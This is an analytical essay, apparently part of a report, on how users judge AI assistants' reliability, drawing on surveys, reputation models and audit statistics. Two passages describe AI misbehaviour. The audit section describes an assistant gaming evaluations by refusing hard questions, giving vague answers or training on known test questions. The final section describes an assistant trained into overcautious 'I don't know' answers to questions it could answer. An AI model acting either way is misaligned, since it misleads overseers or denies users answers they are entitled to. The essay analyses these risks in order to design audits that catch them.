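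Many workers say they check AI output. The Conway Daily Sun article describes a survey of 500 US workers that a law firm commissioned in September 2026. In it, 35% said they always verify AI answers before using them, 33% said usually, 26% sometimes, and 6% rarely or never. In a survey by Resume Now, a company that sells an AI résumé builder, 40% of workers said they review AI output every time. Cawley (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them, but neither survey supports a claim that strong.

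In the Resume Now survey, 17% of respondents said they review AI output only when something seems off, so they will probably miss most errors that agree with what they already believe.

People's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. In the law firm's survey, 40% of those who said they always verify answers admitted using an answer they suspected was wrong, and 32% said a wrong AI answer had caused a problem in their work, about the same as the 30% in the whole sample. Checking may still have helped, because people who check are more likely to recognise when an AI error has caused a problem. Another 24% of the whole sample did not know whether an AI error had ever caused them a problem.

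A direct test would compare users' estimates of an assistant's error rate on their own questions with the measured rate. Less direct evidence comes from three experiments with 1,372 people at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. When an AI gave a confident wrong answer, 73% of participants accepted it. Using the AI also made them more confident in wrong answers.

### When one product's errors lower trust in another

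An error by one assistant should lower trust in other companies' assistants if users think the products are alike. The effect can be calculated the same way as the effect of a chemistry error on trust in an assistant's history answers, and it is largest for someone who thinks all AI assistants are the same type.

Trent (2026) argues in *When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* that most people treat AI as a single category, so when one chatbot invents a fact, they conclude that AI in general invents facts, and that headlines encourage this conclusion. Trent cites falling trust in AI generally, but that could also happen if each company lost trust through its own errors.

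Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung tested the idea more directly in 13 experiments published in 2023, mostly about government services. Learning of one algorithm's failure lowered people's opinion of another algorithm more than learning of one person's failure lowered their opinion of another person. The researchers found that people see less difference between AI systems than between humans. Their experiments did not involve competing chatbots, whose brands may help users tell them apart.

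Some spillover is reasonable. In Saturn's test, even the best model failed 39% of the time, so someone who catches one chatbot making a tax error has good reason to check the others. But the worst free model failed 82% of the time, so the models differ too much to be treated as one type.

Shared reputations weaken the incentive to avoid errors. If ten equally large developers shared one reputation, each would bear only a tenth of the loss in trust that its own errors caused. A developer that spent more on accuracy would share the benefit with its nine rivals.

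### What a new version does to an old record

An old record should be less informative after an assistant's developer replaces the underlying model. Suppose that each update has a probability s of breaking the link with the previous version. If the link breaks, the new version is good or poor regardless of what the old one was. The user's confidence then becomes:

new reputation = (1 − s) × old reputation + s × share of new versions that are good

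Take the user whose confidence fell from 90% to 47% after one discovered error. If 90% of new versions are good, the user's confidence should recover as follows, even without any further evidence:

| Chance that an update breaks the link (s) | After one update | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| 30% | 60% | 69% | 83% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

At s = 30%, two updates remove about half of the effect of the old error. The effect of a good record shrinks in the same way. Someone who was 99% sure that the assistant was good should be only 92% sure after five such updates without new evidence.

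Oumi's test shows that an update can improve one trait and worsen another. After the update, a user who had learned that Google's summaries were sometimes wrong but usually cited a relevant source would have been too pessimistic about the answers and too optimistic about the citations. Users should therefore revise their view of each trait separately, but they may not know that the model has changed.

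It is less clear whether users do this. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife whose shape, weight and edge keep changing, so the cook has to relearn it every time. If the comparison holds, frequent updates could make a tool harder to trust even if each version is better than the last. But the comparison is an opinion, and the developer surveys do not separate the effect of updates from that of newly discovered errors.

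If users quickly forget an old version's errors after an update, the developer has less incentive to prevent them. But updates also renew users' uncertainty about the assistant, which could help a reputation last, by Cripps and colleagues' reasoning.

### Why use can grow while trust falls

Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, but the share with a favourable view of the tools fell from 72% to 60% between 2024 and 2025. Southern's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (2026) reports figures from June 2026 showing that about half of US adults used chatbots and 60% read AI Overviews, but more people expected AI to harm society than to help it.

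People can reasonably use an assistant they do not trust, especially if its answers are quick to check. Suppose it takes a developer 30 minutes to write a piece of code and five minutes to check an assistant's version. If the code is wrong, the developer writes it from scratch. An assistant that is right 80% of the time saves 19 minutes on average (0.8 × 30 − 5). If the developer's estimate of its accuracy falls to 60%, the expected saving is still 13 minutes. The assistant would save time on average as long as it was right more than about 17% of the time.

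The result changes if checking is slow. If it takes 20 minutes, an assistant that is right 60% of the time loses the developer two minutes per attempt. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) describes an argument by Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, that this "verification burden" offsets gains in productivity. She points out that people usually know when they have finished writing something, but have no clear sign that they have checked enough. Wilkins's conclusion that AI is more trouble than it is worth does not follow for tasks where checking is quick.

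Low stakes are another reason to keep using an assistant, since ideas for dinner don't need to be as accurate as a drug dose. Users can also check only the answers that matter, or ask somebody else about them. According to The Decoder, three quarters of developers said they would still ask a person for help when they did not trust an AI's answer. *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that 97% of more than 1,000 US workers rely first on their own judgement or that of colleagues and managers.

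Selective checking does not seem to work as well as it could. In the law firm's survey, 113 workers had used AI for legal, financial or compliance questions, and 43% of them said a wrong answer had caused them a problem. Yet 64% of this group did not always check AI answers, compared with 65% of the whole sample. The question about checking covered everything they used AI for, so some of them may have checked the important answers and skipped the rest.

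Some people also use AI despite doubting it. In the same survey, 42% of workers admitted to using an answer they suspected was wrong, because it was quicker or because the AI sounded sure. Desmarais (2025) describes a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, in which over two thirds used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output without evaluating it and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

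Employers could do more to guide these choices. Only 22% of workers in the law firm's survey said their employer had a written policy requiring them to verify AI output. Lockey and Gillespie report in *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* that employees with more training and knowledge of AI use it more critically and make fewer errors. This correlation doesn't establish that training causes the difference, because careful employees may be more likely to seek training.

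### Random audits

The simplest remedy for an incomplete record is to check a random sample of answers thoroughly. If an assistant has an error rate e, the probability of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is:

(1 − e)ⁿ

At an error rate of 1%, 300 answers will all be right only 4.9% of the time. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 answers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For n answers without an error, the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such answers.

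The result depends on how well the auditor checks. An auditor who notices 80% of errors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.25%. The result also applies only to the version of the assistant and the mix of questions in the sample. A low error rate on recipes and translations is weak evidence of a low error rate on tax advice, so each subject needs its own sample.

Auditing 300 answers takes 50 hours at ten minutes each, and specialist questions take longer. Requiring a perfect result would also reject many good assistants, since one with an error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 300 answers without an error. Publishing the number of errors found and the range of error rates consistent with it is fairer.

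If an audit counts only wrong answers, an assistant can pass by refusing difficult questions or answering them vaguely. Experts in several of the earlier models did the same when only bold advice was checked. Auditors should report how many questions the assistant declined or failed to answer usefully. They should also sample questions from ordinary use after the assistant has answered them, because a developer that knows the questions in advance can train its model on them.

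### Corrections, shared records and unanswerable questions

A developer could publish corrections when it discovers errors, and notify the users who received the wrong answers. Users could then undo some of the harm and would not have to discover every error themselves. The developer would have to investigate complaints and keep enough data to find the people affected, which costs money and reduces users' privacy.

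Publishing corrections can also make a developer seem less careful than it is. Suppose two assistants have each made 100 errors. One developer finds and publishes 50 of them, while the other does not look, and users discover five. Anyone who compares only the known errors will think the first assistant is ten times worse. This gives the first developer a reason to stop looking. Publishing the number of answers checked alongside the number of errors found would help readers compare the assistants fairly.

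Users could also pool the errors they discover in a shared record, as Charlotin's database does for court cases. A user who asks 100 questions and discovers 5% of the errors in the answers will discover 0.1 errors on average if the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and 1 if it is wrong 20% of the time. A thousand such users would discover about 100 errors at the lower error rate and 1,000 at the higher one, a difference too large to be due to chance.

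Pooling reports still leaves the detection rate unknown. If users of the better assistant discovered half of its errors, they would also report about 1,000 errors, and the two assistants would look equally bad. People might submit false reports about a competitor's product, or report surprising answers more often than familiar mistakes. Somebody would have to verify the reports, remove private information and record which version gave each answer.

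A random audit can correct a shared record. If an audit estimates the error rate at 2%, and users have reported 100 errors in 100,000 answers, they are discovering about 5% of errors. The audit must be fairly large to give a precise estimate. Six errors in a sample of 300 give an error rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%.

Finally, reviewers could report whether the assistant had enough information to answer each question. Backus and Little showed that such reports can deter bluffs that checking only the answer would reward. Oumi similarly tested both whether Google's summaries were true and whether the cited sources supported them. These reviews are easy if the assistant works from a few documents, but can require an expert if it draws on everything it has learned.

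Reviewers' mistakes could lead an AI assistant to admit ignorance too often. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are answerable, and reviewers wrongly label 10% of those as unanswerable while correctly labelling the other ten. Nine of the 19 questions they call unanswerable do have answers, so an assistant that answered those nine correctly would appear to have bluffed. An assistant trained to avoid being penalized for bluffing would start to say "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Reviewers can reduce this risk by rechecking any question they labelled unanswerable if the assistant's answer cites a source they can check.
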